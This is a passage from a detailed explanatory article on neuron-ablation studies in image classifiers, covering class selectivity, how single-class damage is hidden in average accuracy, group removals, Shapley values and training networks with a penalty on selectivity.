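The experiment also measured selectivity only for output classes, and Morcos and colleagues state that their results might not extend to selectivity for other features. A neuron that responds to wheels may respond equally to cars, lorries and bicycles, which lowers its class selectivity even though people can easily name what it detects. DeepMind's blog post about the work, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), made the broader claim that easily interpretable "cat neurons" were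 no more important than confusing ones. The experiment supports this only if "interpretable" means responding to a single output class.

At least one other kind of selectivity does seem to matter. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a 2018 study by Ukita of neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle. Removing the neurons most selective for angle lowered accuracy more than removing the least selective ones. According to Amjad and colleagues, this was true in early layers, while removing neurons in deeper layers had little effect overall.

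### A bed neuron and a waterfall neuron

Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and on Places365. They removed one neuron at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero. They recorded overall accuracy and the change in accuracy for every class.

One neuron in the last convolutional layer of the scene-classifying AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 percentage points and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs.

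In the AlexNet trained to classify objects, removing a neuron that responds to signs on a white background reduced accuracy most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. These objects are otherwise unrelated, but all three often have lettering. It would be hard to guess what the neuron detects from the affected classes alone.

For more than half the neurons in the scene classifier's last convolutional layer, removing that neuron alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. But removing a single neuron never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point in any of the three layers that Zhou, Sun and colleagues plotted. They concluded that both sides' measurements were right, and that overall accuracy doesn't show the damage to individual classes.

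### How the damage disappears in the average

When every class has the same number of test photographs, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops in the individual classes. If one class out of K loses d points and the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by d/K. For a loss of 50 points, this gives:

| Test | Classes | Drop in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST or CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5 points |
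| Places365 | 365 | 0.14 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.05 points |

The same calculation works for the bed neuron. Zhou, Sun and colleagues report 200 test photographs per class, or 73,000 in total. A drop of 0.2 points is about 146 photographs. Youth hostels account for 46 of these and bedrooms for 30, so the other 363 classes together lost about 70 more than they gained. (The two overall accuracies are rounded, so the true total could be anywhere from about 73 to 219.)

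An average over all classes also gives high scores to neurons that help every class a little. If removing an edge detector lowered accuracy on each of the 365 scene classes by 0.5 points, overall accuracy would also fall by 0.5 points. That is more than three times the drop from removing the waterfall neuron, if that neuron affected only waterfalls. In the ranking by worst-hit class, the waterfall neuron would come first, with a score 100 times the edge detector's. Both rankings are reasonable, but only the ranking by worst-hit class can show that a neuron is a specialist.

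This explains why a ResNet trained on ImageNet could have contained crucial specialists that Morcos and colleagues did not notice. The explanation is weaker for their other two networks, which have only ten classes. If removing a specialist lowered accuracy on its class by 50 points, overall accuracy would fall by five points, which would be hard to miss. The two correlations they report as numbers, 0.095 and −0.428, both come from these ten-class networks.

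Setting a neuron to zero changes nothing for a photograph to which its response was already zero everywhere. A highly selective neuron does not respond to most photographs, so removing it can affect only the few that activate it. This is true for any number of classes, and may also partly explain why removing more selective neurons tends to do less overall damage.

Gains in some classes can also offset losses in others. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that removing a neuron slightly improved accuracy on a few classes that had no apparent connection with what the neuron detects. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing 10% or 25% of the filters in a layer of VGG-19 also improved accuracy on some classes.

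Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, looked for such offsetting in AlexNet and VGG-19. They removed every neuron, one at a time, from two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons each and tested the networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the five easiest in each category. Removing more selective neurons again did less damage overall. In AlexNet, the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43 in the first of these layers and −0.09 in the second.

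Kanda and colleagues then picked 597 neurons in AlexNet's first fully connected layer that were more selective than the median and whose removal had improved the network's overall performance. Removing one of these neurons typically made the network worse at the neuron's own category and better at the others. The improvement on other categories was almost guaranteed, because they had chosen neurons whose removal helped overall, and the other 999 categories make up nearly all of the overall score. Choosing neurons this way did not guarantee damage to their own categories, so that damage supports the view that selective neurons are specialised.

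### Can a neuron's properties predict the damage?

The plots in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* are easy to misread, because they show a drop in accuracy as a negative number. A class that falls from 60% to 45% appears at −15. When the text reports a "negative correlation" between selectivity and the largest class drop, it means that more selective neurons do more damage. Morcos and colleagues count damage as positive, so their −0.428 means that more selective neurons do less. The table below counts damage as positive throughout and shows what tends to happen in the scene-classifying AlexNet as each property increases:

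| Property of the neuron | Damage to overall accuracy | Damage to the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | Less | More |
| Correlation with the predicted probability of a class | Less | More |
| Concept alignment (IoU) | Less | More, but less consistently |
| Total size of the neuron's weights | More | More |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the overall column agrees with the findings of Morcos and colleagues. But their main evidence that selectivity matters is the last column, where they describe the relationship with selectivity as particularly strong. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put the correlation at about −0.22 (with drops as negative numbers) and call it relatively weak. Theirs is the better description, because a correlation of that size means that the ranking by selectivity accounts for only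 about 5% of the variation in the ranking by damage. They add that some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

Concept alignment, the overlap score from Network Dissection, is the measure closest to whether a neuron can be named. It predicted damage to the worst-hit class less well than selectivity did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that neurons aligned with a concept contribute to many classes. A lamp detector, for instance, might help a little in recognising bedrooms, hotel rooms and living rooms without being essential to any of them. The relationship was reversed for overall accuracy, which fell less when better aligned neurons were removed.

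These results give little support to the strong form of the claim that semantic neurons matter, namely that removing one does more harm than removing another neuron from the same layer. The claim fails for overall accuracy and holds only weakly for the worst-hit class. The bed and waterfall neurons show that a nameable neuron can be very important to a class, but the researchers picked these examples from 256 neurons, whereas the correlations describe the whole layer.

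The selectivity index may predict damage poorly because it ignores how strongly a neuron responds. A neuron with average responses of 0.06 and 0.02 has the same selectivity, 0.5, as one with responses of 6 and 2, although the second will usually have far more influence on the next layer. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) grouped the neurons in four networks by how selective and how active they were, measuring selectivity as the difference between averages. Removing the group that was both most selective for a class and most active reduced accuracy on that class the most. Hayne and colleagues suggest that Zhou, Sun and colleagues found only a weak correlation because ranking by selectivity alone mixes these neurons with selective but weakly active ones.

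A neuron's properties may help predict which class will suffer most from its removal, even when they are poor predictors of how much damage the removal does. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested this with five copies of AlexNet trained on Places from different random starting weights. They fitted a simple statistical model to the neurons in the last convolutional layer of three copies, then used it to predict the worst-hit class for each neuron in the other two. The model was right 38.67% of the time when given a neuron's alignment with every concept in Broden, and 38.08% of the time when given its selectivity for every class.

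A random guess among 365 classes would be right 0.27% of the time, so both properties are informative. A fair baseline is probably somewhat higher, since some classes may be hit worst by the removal of many different neurons. Zhou, Sun and colleagues say that concept alignment did better than the other properties, but the two test networks have only 512 such neurons between them, and the percentages correspond to 198 and 195 correct predictions, a difference of three.

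The model named the wrong class in more than 60% of cases. Leavitt and Morcos point out that removing a neuron does not always reduce accuracy most for the class that neuron responds to most.

### Removing random mixtures instead of neurons

Removing almost anything from a network might lower accuracy on some class, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared removing single neurons with removing random mixtures of neurons. To remove a mixture, they applied a random rotation to the layer, as in the Network Dissection experiment, set one of the resulting mixtures to zero, and then reversed the rotation.

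In the earlier example of a bed neuron and a snow neuron, a bed gives the mixtures r₁ = 7.1 and r₂ = −7.1. Setting r₁ to zero and reversing the rotation only halves the bed neuron's response, from 10 to 5, and gives the snow neuron a false response of −5 instead of 0. With 256 neurons, if only one is active, removing a random mixture takes away on average just 1/256, or 0.4%, of its response and slightly changes the responses of the other 255.

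Removing a single neuron reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing a random mixture of neurons did, both in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and in the last group of layers of the ResNet. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that Zhou, Sun and colleagues had to magnify the graph's scale 1,000 times to make it visible. The comparison is fair in that all the mixtures together have the same total squared response as all the neurons. Information about particular classes is therefore more concentrated in individual neurons than it would be by chance.

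However, this applies to neurons whether or not people can name them. The test compares single neurons with mixtures of neurons, so it provides no evidence that a bed detector matters more than an unnameable neuron in the same layer.

The concentration also depends on how the network was trained. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues applied it to half the neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Removing any single neuron from that layer then did much less damage to the worst-hit class than it had without dropout, and Network Dissection found far fewer nameable neurons there. Overall accuracy was 2% lower. In the layer before, removing single neurons did more damage than without dropout, as if the specialisation had moved back a layer.

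Batch normalisation, the rescaling step that reduced the number of concept detectors in AlexNet, had a similar effect in every convolutional layer, and accuracy stayed about the same. Morcos and colleagues likewise found less selective neurons in CIFAR-10 networks trained with it. They used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks unless they were testing its effect, whereas the AlexNet with the bed and waterfall neurons had none. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the networks themselves, since one side was looking for specialists in networks whose training discourages them. (Leavitt and Morcos later went further and penalised selectivity directly during training.)

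### The worst of 365 classes

The largest drop in accuracy for any single class is the maximum of hundreds of measurements, each with some random error. The class with the largest drop is likely to be one whose test photographs happened to exaggerate it, so this figure tends to overstate the real damage.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) studies the same statistical problem in measuring how unequally a model performs for different groups of people. It proves that the largest measured deviation from the average overstates the true one. In simulations with 5,000 people, the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous.

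The size of the error here depends on how many photographs change between right and wrong when a neuron is removed. Suppose that removing a neuron does no real harm to any class but changes the result for some borderline photographs. In an average class of 200 photographs, two go from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. If these changes are independent, the average class loses nothing, but the worst of the 365 classes will typically lose about six photographs, or 3 percentage points. The standard held-out validation set of Places365 has only 100 photographs per class, so the false drop would be about 4.5 points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with 50 test photographs each, it would be nearly 8.

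Chance alone could hardly explain the largest drops in accuracy. Removing the waterfall neuron reduced the number of correctly classified waterfall photographs by 100 out of 200. For chance to lower the worst-hit class's accuracy by 10 percentage points, almost a quarter of all photographs would have to switch between right and wrong, which is implausible when only one of 256 neurons is missing. Random errors also would not concentrate in youth hostels and bedrooms when the bed neuron is removed, or in waterfalls, fountains and hot springs when the waterfall neuron is removed. The small gains occurred in unrelated classes and look much more like chance.

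The claim that more than half the neurons each lower some class's accuracy by over 10 points when removed is less certain. A neuron whose removal truly lowers a class's accuracy by 7 or 8 points could easily appear to lower it by more than 10, so the true share is probably lower. The worst-hit class is chosen the same way for random mixtures, so the gap between neurons and mixtures is more reliable than the height of either curve. Random error may also weaken the correlations with selectivity and concept alignment, because it changes the ranking of neurons whose removal does similar damage. Using half the photographs to find the worst-hit class and the other half to measure its drop would avoid overstating the drop.

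The problem is worse when measuring individual weights, which are smaller parts of a network than neurons. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) ranked weights by how much accuracy changed when each was set to zero. In large networks such as ResNet, the changes were barely distinguishable from noise, so the ranking was most reliable for small networks.

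Zhou, Sun and colleagues also removed several neurons one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing five neurons this way lowered accuracy for that class by 28 points on average, and removing ten, or 4% of the layer, lowered it by more than 40. For the classes they plotted individually, accuracy was very low after 10 to 15 removals. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

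Researchers still use random neurons as a comparison. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that removing selected groups of neurons from transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for removing the same number of random neurons.

Choosing neurons step by step can also overstate the damage. Each step picks, from about 250 remaining neurons, the one whose removal hurts accuracy most. If the same photographs are used to choose the neurons and measure the damage, chance inflates the result at each step, which doesn't happen with randomly chosen neurons. A stricter comparison would choose random mixtures by the same step-by-step procedure, or test the chosen neurons on new photographs. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points. A class in this network seems to depend heavily on a small set of neurons, and removing each one alone can miss this when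 several have the same function.

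## Removing groups of neurons

In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed neurons from a VGG-16 trained on Places365. On average, removing the 20 neurons that mattered most for a given scene, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, left the network barely better than guessing at recognising that scene. The neurons that mattered most for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, which suggests that the network recognises a scene by what is in it. But they chose the neurons by how much their removal reduced accuracy and looked at the labels afterwards, so the experiment is weaker evidence that nameable neurons matter than it first appears.

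### Labels from a segmentation model

The 2017 version of Network Dissection worked only with photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Bau and colleagues replaced these outlines with a segmentation model, a separate network that predicts which object, part or material each pixel belongs to. This model can outline objects in any photograph, so they could label VGG-16's neurons using 36,500 new photographs of the 365 kinds of scene that VGG-16 had learned to classify.

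The list of possible labels grew to about 1,800: 335 kinds of object, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. Most of the parts are the top, bottom, left or right half of an object, rather than things like wheels or legs. The cut-off for a label is still an IoU of 0.04, but a neuron now counts as active at the top 1% of its values instead of the top 0.5%.

The segmentation model makes many mistakes. Its average IoU with the correct outlines is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A good detector can therefore go unlabelled if the segmentation model misses the object.

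In the last convolutional layer, Bau and colleagues found neurons for 93 concepts: 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours. Two layers earlier, they found neurons for more parts (25) but only 28 kinds of object.

One neuron in the last layer responds to aeroplanes. Five of the 365 scene categories relate to aviation, such as "hangar" and "runway", but the training labels don't include aeroplanes, and not every photograph in these categories contains one. The neuron's IoU for "airplane" was 9.0%. Bau and colleagues also tested the neuron on ImageNet, which has two aeroplane categories, "airliner" and "warplane". They could tell aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, by checking only whether the neuron's strongest response to a photograph exceeded a fixed threshold.

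That figure gives equal weight to aeroplanes and to everything else, although only 100 of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set are of aeroplanes. If the neuron were right 85.6% of the time on both groups, it would pick out 86 aeroplanes and about 7,200 other pictures. The neuron carries a lot of information about aeroplanes, but Gale and colleagues' objection to the term "object detector" applies to it too.

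### Twenty neurons for each scene

To rank the neurons for a scene, Bau and colleagues removed each one alone and measured how much worse the network became at telling that scene from all the others. They ranked the neurons on training photographs and then tested the removal of whole groups on new ones, so chance does not inflate the damage. For ski resorts, they found:

| Neurons removed from the last convolutional layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
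|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The middle column averages the network's accuracy on ski resorts and its accuracy on all other scenes. If the intact network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63 of the 100 ski resorts in the test. On the same assumption, it recognises 28 without the four most important neurons and seven without the top 20.

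Accuracy over all scenes fell by 0.7 percentage points, or about 255 photographs. Only 100 of the test photographs show ski resorts, so most of the loss must come from other scenes that depend on some of the same neurons.

The 77.7% is harder to interpret, because a network that recognised 95% of ski resorts but also mistook 40% of all other photographs for ski resorts would score 77.5%. Such mistakes are plausible in a network that has kept only the neurons most useful for ski resorts and misclassifies 98% of all photographs. The 20 neurons are enough to separate ski resorts from many other scenes, but the network may not recognise ski resorts as it did before.

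Bau and colleagues repeated the test for every scene, each time with a new list of the 20 neurons most important to that scene. Removing those 20 neurons lowered a scene's score to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 instead lowered it by an average of only 3.6 points. The lists have 7,300 places in total and the layer has only 512 neurons, so the average neuron is on about 14 lists. Most of these neurons therefore cannot be specialists for a single scene.

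The same neurons are also involved in adversarial attacks, which change a photograph too slightly for people to notice but make the classifier give a wrong answer. After one attack, the network classified a ski resort as a bedroom. The neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less, while neurons for beds, heads and sofas responded where there were none. Across 1,000 attacked photographs, the neurons whose responses changed most were those most important to the true scene or the false one.

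### Chosen for their effect, named afterwards

Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detectors break scene recognition into simpler tasks, such as finding snow and finding mountains. The ski resort example fits this well. But the 20 neurons were chosen because removing them lowers accuracy on ski resorts, so accuracy would fall whatever they respond to. The test shows that recognising a scene depends on few neurons in this layer, but not that those neurons matter because they match concepts, or that 20 equally active neurons without labels would matter less.

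For each neuron, Bau and colleagues counted the scenes for which it was among the four most important neurons. Neurons that were important to many scenes matched concepts better, as measured by IoU, than neurons that were important to only one scene or none.

Some of this relationship may result from how IoU works. Suppose a neuron detects chairlifts perfectly, and chairlifts appear only in ski resorts, where they take up a tenth of each picture. Chairlifts then cover about 0.027% of all the pixels in the test photographs. The neuron normally marks 1% of all pixels, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.027, which is too low for a label. A neuron for trees could score up to 0.1 if trees cover 10% of the pixels. Concepts that appear in many scenes can therefore reach a higher IoU, and neurons that detect them are also more likely to be important to many scenes.

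The finding also seems to conflict with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, which reported in 2018 that removing neurons with better concept alignment lowers overall accuracy less. Both can be true, because one measures a neuron's importance for individual scenes and the other measures accuracy across all scenes. Suppose that removing a tree neuron lowers accuracy on ten scenes by six points each. It may be among the four most important neurons for all ten, but overall accuracy falls by only 60/365, or 0.16 points. Removing a neuron with no label might lower accuracy on every scene by 0.3 points. Overall accuracy would then fall by almost twice as much, although the neuron might not be among the top four for any scene.

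The 2018 paper's explanation, that aligned neurons contribute to many classes, also agrees with the later finding. However, the two results come from different networks, an AlexNet and a VGG-16, and neither study made both measurements on the same one. Together they suggest that nameable neurons noticeably affect more scenes than other neurons do, but not that they contribute more to accuracy in total.

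A more direct test would be to choose neurons by their labels and then remove them. Bau and colleagues did this in a different kind of network, which generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 neurons that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% and left the buildings intact.

### Duplicate neurons

Ranking neurons by the effect of removing each one alone can miss important neurons when another neuron does the same job. For example, a network might recognise bedrooms with just two neurons, A and B. Each outputs 10 if the photograph contains a bed and 0 otherwise. The next layer adds the two outputs and answers "bedroom" if the sum is above 5. In this example, the network is right 90% of the time with both neurons, but with both removed it would have to guess and would be right 50% of the time.

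Removing either A or B alone does not reduce accuracy, because the other still supplies 10. Removing both reduces it by 40 points. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the network needs at least one of them.

Amjad and colleagues therefore removed neurons cumulatively. They ranked the neurons in a layer and removed more and more of them, starting from the top or the bottom of the ranking. In the third hidden layer of their fully connected networks for CIFAR-10, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 made classification impossible, while removing all the others had almost no effect. In the fourth hidden layer, which had 500 neurons, the network lost all ability to classify only after they removed about 250. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy, so the layer had far more neurons than the network needed.

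VGG-16's last convolutional layer looks more like the third of these layers than the fourth. If the network had a second set of neurons that could recognise ski resorts, removing the 20 most important neurons for that scene would have done less damage. Pairs like A and B would not appear on Bau and colleagues' lists, because removing either neuron alone does nothing. But such pairs cannot matter much for most scenes, because removing all the neurons that were not on a scene's list lowered its score by only a few points.

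Neurons with the same label are not necessarily duplicates. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, found more than a hundred neurons related to dogs in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To estimate redundancy, they match each neuron with the other neuron whose exemplar images are most similar, then average these similarities over the whole set. But they caution that neurons with similar meanings may have different functions. For example, one neuron may respond to a zebra's stripes and another to a striped fish's, and a classifier may need both to tell the animals apart.

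Neurons can also be useful only in combination, which is the opposite of redundancy. In an example from Amjad and colleagues, each of two neurons is active for half the images in either class, so neither has any class selectivity or is any help alone. But an image belongs to the first class when exactly one of the two is active and to the second otherwise, so together they determine the class.

### Sharing out the credit

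The Shapley value takes such combinations into account. It comes from game theory, where it divides a reward among players who earned it together. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treat the neurons of a network as the players and its performance as the reward. If V(S) is the performance when only the neurons in group S are working, the value of neuron i in a network with n neurons is

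φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] ÷ C(n − 1, |S|).

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain neuron i, including the empty group. The expression in square brackets is how much performance improves when neuron i is added to the group. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of size |S| that exclude neuron i, and dividing by it gives every group size the same total weight. The formula gives the average improvement in performance from adding neuron i when the neurons are added to an empty network one at a time in random order.

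For the two bed neurons, let V be the number of percentage points above guessing. With no neurons V is 0, and with A, B or both it is 40. Neuron A can join the empty group, where it adds 40 points, or join B, where it adds nothing:

φ_A = ½ × [(40 − 0)/1 + (40 − 40)/1] = 20.

B also gets 20, so the two values add up to the 40 points the neurons are worth together. Both duplicates therefore get credit under the Shapley value, which they don't when neurons are removed one at a time.

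If the next layer instead answers "bedroom" only when the sum is above 15, the network needs both neurons. A adds nothing to the empty group and 40 points to B, so its value is again ½ × (0 + 40) = 20. The two networks have the same Shapley values, although removing A loses no points in the first and all 40 in the second. A high value means that a neuron contributes to the network's performance, but removing that neuron may not reduce performance.

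With ten duplicates instead of two, each would have a value of only 4. A concept that many neurons detect equally well can therefore look unimportant in a ranking by Shapley value too.

Ghorbani and Zou chose this formula because it is the only one with three properties they consider fair. A neuron that never affects performance gets zero, two interchangeable neurons get the same value, and if performance is the sum of two scores, a neuron's value is the sum of its values for those scores.

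### Thirty neurons out of 17,216

Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to Inception-v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet. It has 17,216 convolutional neurons, which they call filters, so using the exact formula would require testing 2 to the power of 17,215 groups for each one. Instead, they removed neurons in random order, recorded how much accuracy fell at each step, and averaged the results over many orders. They stopped each run once accuracy dropped below a set level, and focused on neurons that might belong in the top 100. The calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

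Removing a neuron here meant fixing its output at its average over many photographs, not at zero, so that the next layer still received a signal of the usual strength. Ghorbani and Zou used half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs to calculate the values and the other half to test the removals:

| Neurons removed | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 10 with the highest values | 38% |
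| 20 with the highest values | 8% |
| 30 with the highest values | No better than guessing |
| 20 chosen at random | 74% |

Thirty neurons are less than 0.2% of the total. When Ghorbani and Zou removed neurons at random, they had to remove about 10% of them, or roughly 1,700, to break the network.

Removing these neurons from Inception-v3 ruined accuracy on every category at once, whereas removing Bau and colleagues' 20 neurons ruined it on one scene and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Most of the 100 neurons with the highest values are in early layers, where the examples that Ghorbani and Zou show respond to white or black, or to vertical stripes. Their examples from later layers respond to how colourful or crowded a picture is. People can name these properties, but they are not objects such as beds or aeroplanes. In this network, the neurons that matter most for overall accuracy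 seem to be general ones that thousands of later neurons depend on.

To find neurons that matter for a single category, Ghorbani and Zou recalculated the values using class accuracy, excluding the 20% of neurons that contributed most to overall accuracy. In all four categories they report (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 neurons sharply reduced class accuracy and left overall accuracy intact. For carousels, class accuracy was 20% after ten removals and 8% after 20. The test used only 25 photographs, so 8% means two correct answers.

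These neurons were more often in deep layers, and some had obvious labels. One of the most important neurons for recognising zebras responds to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one neuron responds to the shape of a dumbbell and another to people with bare arms, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often show someone holding them. As in the VGG-16 experiment, the researchers chose the neurons by their effect and interpreted them afterwards.

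Groups of neurons chosen by Shapley value did more damage when removed than groups chosen by the size of their weights, the strength of their responses or the effect of removing each neuron alone. Bau and colleagues used the last method, so their lists of 20 neurons are probably not the most damaging possible.

A neuron can also have a negative value, which means the network does better without it. Ghorbani and Zou trained a smaller network, SqueezeNet, to classify photographs of faces as male or female, and tested it on a collection balanced by sex and skin colour. It classified only 54.7% of black women correctly. Removing the neurons with the most negative values raised this to 81.9% and increased average accuracy on the collection from 84.9% to 91.7%.

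They also trained a SqueezeNet with dropout, which should encourage redundancy. Removing the new network's most valuable neurons did less damage, but removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

### Choosing neurons by what they respond to

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, selected neurons by what they respond to before measuring the damage from removing them. They borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find face-selective areas in the human brain. They showed an AlexNet pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, written words and other objects, and used a statistical test to find neurons that responded more strongly to one of the first four categories than to the rest.

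The AlexNet had learned from ImageNet's photographs without their category labels. It was trained only to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. Even so, 35.7% of the neurons in its first fully connected layer were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. To test recognition, Prince and colleagues added a final layer trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The correct category was among the network's five highest-ranked categories for 61.5% of photographs.

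They then set all the face-selective neurons to zero throughout the network. In the ten categories where accuracy fell most, it dropped by an average of 53.2 points on this five-guess measure. Removing the scene-selective neurons instead raised accuracy on the same ten categories by 2.4 points. The researchers chose the ten categories using one set of photographs and measured the drop on another, so chance does not explain its size.

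ImageNet has no category for faces, but removing face-selective neurons most impaired the recognition of several dog breeds and of objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Removing body-selective neurons mostly affected animals and clothing, and removing scene-selective neurons affected places and large objects. These effects are roughly what one would expect from the labels. Less predictably, removing word-selective neurons impaired the recognition of insects, as well as padlocks, wallets and book jackets. Prince and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may contain too few letters and words, or that early experience with thin-lined objects such as insects may form the basis for representing letters and words later.

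How strongly a category normally activated a group of neurons predicted the category's loss of accuracy better than the group's label did. Categories that activated a group more strongly lost more accuracy when it was removed. The average correlation between activation and the change in accuracy was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between categories. When Prince and colleagues removed random groups of the same size from each layer, the correlation was close to zero and no category lost much more accuracy than the others.

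The comparison with random groups makes this better evidence than the ski resort test that a neuron's meaning is related to its function. The loss of accuracy is concentrated in particular categories when the removed neurons respond to the same kind of thing, but not when they are chosen at random. However, the comparison covers only which categories lose accuracy, not how much is lost in total. The groups were also much larger than 20 neurons and came from every layer, so the 53-point drop is weak evidence of how important any single face neuron is.

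AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, carried out a similar test on the vision transformer that processes images in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures, sound and text. Suppressing the 10% of its neurons most selective for faces reduced the identification of faces almost to zero but left the recognition of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing neurons selective for bodies, scenes or objects hardly affected the identification of faces. When the researchers artificially activated 15% of the face-selective neurons, the model reported faces in nearly all pictures, whatever they showed.

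The model had first been retrained so that neurons with similar responses lay close together on an imaginary sheet, as they do in the visual cortex. The retraining did not lower the model's scores on a standard test, but it may have made the groups more uniform than in an ordinary transformer.

### How many neurons a transformer can lose

Some recent experiments on transformers remove learned features instead of the network's own neurons. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), for example, describes training an additional network to re-express a transformer's internal values as a larger set of features that are meant to be easier to interpret. For each ImageNet category, the researchers fixed the ten most important features at their average values. In CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, mean accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while fixing random features made little difference.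 Each feature may combine the responses of many neurons, so the result does not show that CLIP depends on ten neurons per category.

Transformers rescale the values in each layer. According to *Granular Concept Circuits*, this can hide the effect of removing neurons on the class scores, even when the network's answer changes. The paper therefore measures accuracy in its tests on transformers, but class scores in its tests on convolutional networks.

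Some networks can lose many more neurons before they fail. InstructBLIP, a model that describes pictures in words, has 239,616 neurons in its image encoder. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that between 8% and 26% of them had to be switched off before the model failed to recognise an object. For dogs, the number was 20,000. But in the Q-Former, a much smaller component that passes information from the image encoder to the language model, switching off 70 of 9,216 neurons was enough.

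The difference may come from how many routes information can take. The language model receives all its information about the picture through the Q-Former, just as all information about a photograph reaches VGG-16's final layers through the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer. In the image encoder, shortcut connections carry information past each layer, and if some neurons are missing, neurons in many other layers can still detect a dog.

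## Training networks with few class-selective neurons

Removing a neuron shows whether a trained network uses it, but not whether the network needed to learn such a neuron. A classifier that relies on a bed neuron in its later layers may fail on bedrooms without it, yet the same design, trained differently, might have recognised bedrooms just as well using neurons that nobody could name. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised class-selective neurons during training, and found that accuracy suffered little and in one case improved. Because the penalty applies to all neurons at once, duplicate neurons cannot mask its effect, as they can when researchers remove one neuron at a time.

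### A penalty for selectivity

Training adjusts a network's weights to make its loss as small as possible. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the usual loss:

loss = −Σ y_c log(ŷ_c) − αS.

The first part measures classification errors. y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network assigns to class c. S is the network's mean class selectivity, measured with the same 0-to-1 index as in the 2018 ablations. Leavitt and Morcos averaged it within each convolutional layer and then across layers, so that late layers, which have more neurons, would not dominate. They left out the output layer, whose neurons have to be class-selective.

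If the researchers choose a negative α, selectivity adds to the loss, so training pushes selectivity down. A positive α pushes it up, and an α of zero leaves training unchanged. The further α is from zero, the more weight selectivity has relative to correct classification. With α = −1, for example, reducing mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 lowers the loss by 0.13. That would offset the increase in loss from giving the correct class a probability of 0.44 instead of 0.50.

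Leavitt and Morcos trained an 18-layer ResNet (ResNet18) on Tiny ImageNet, which contains 64×64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. They also trained a 20-layer ResNet (ResNet20) and a network similar to VGG-16 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each value of α they trained 20 copies from different random starting points, which let them measure ResNet18's average accuracy to within about 0.2 points.

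### Less selectivity, and more

| Network | Usual mean selectivity | Reduced to about | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | no clear change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.09 (2.5-fold) | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.01 (20-fold) | −2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.07 (5-fold) | −0.5 points |
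| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 (10-fold) | −1 point |

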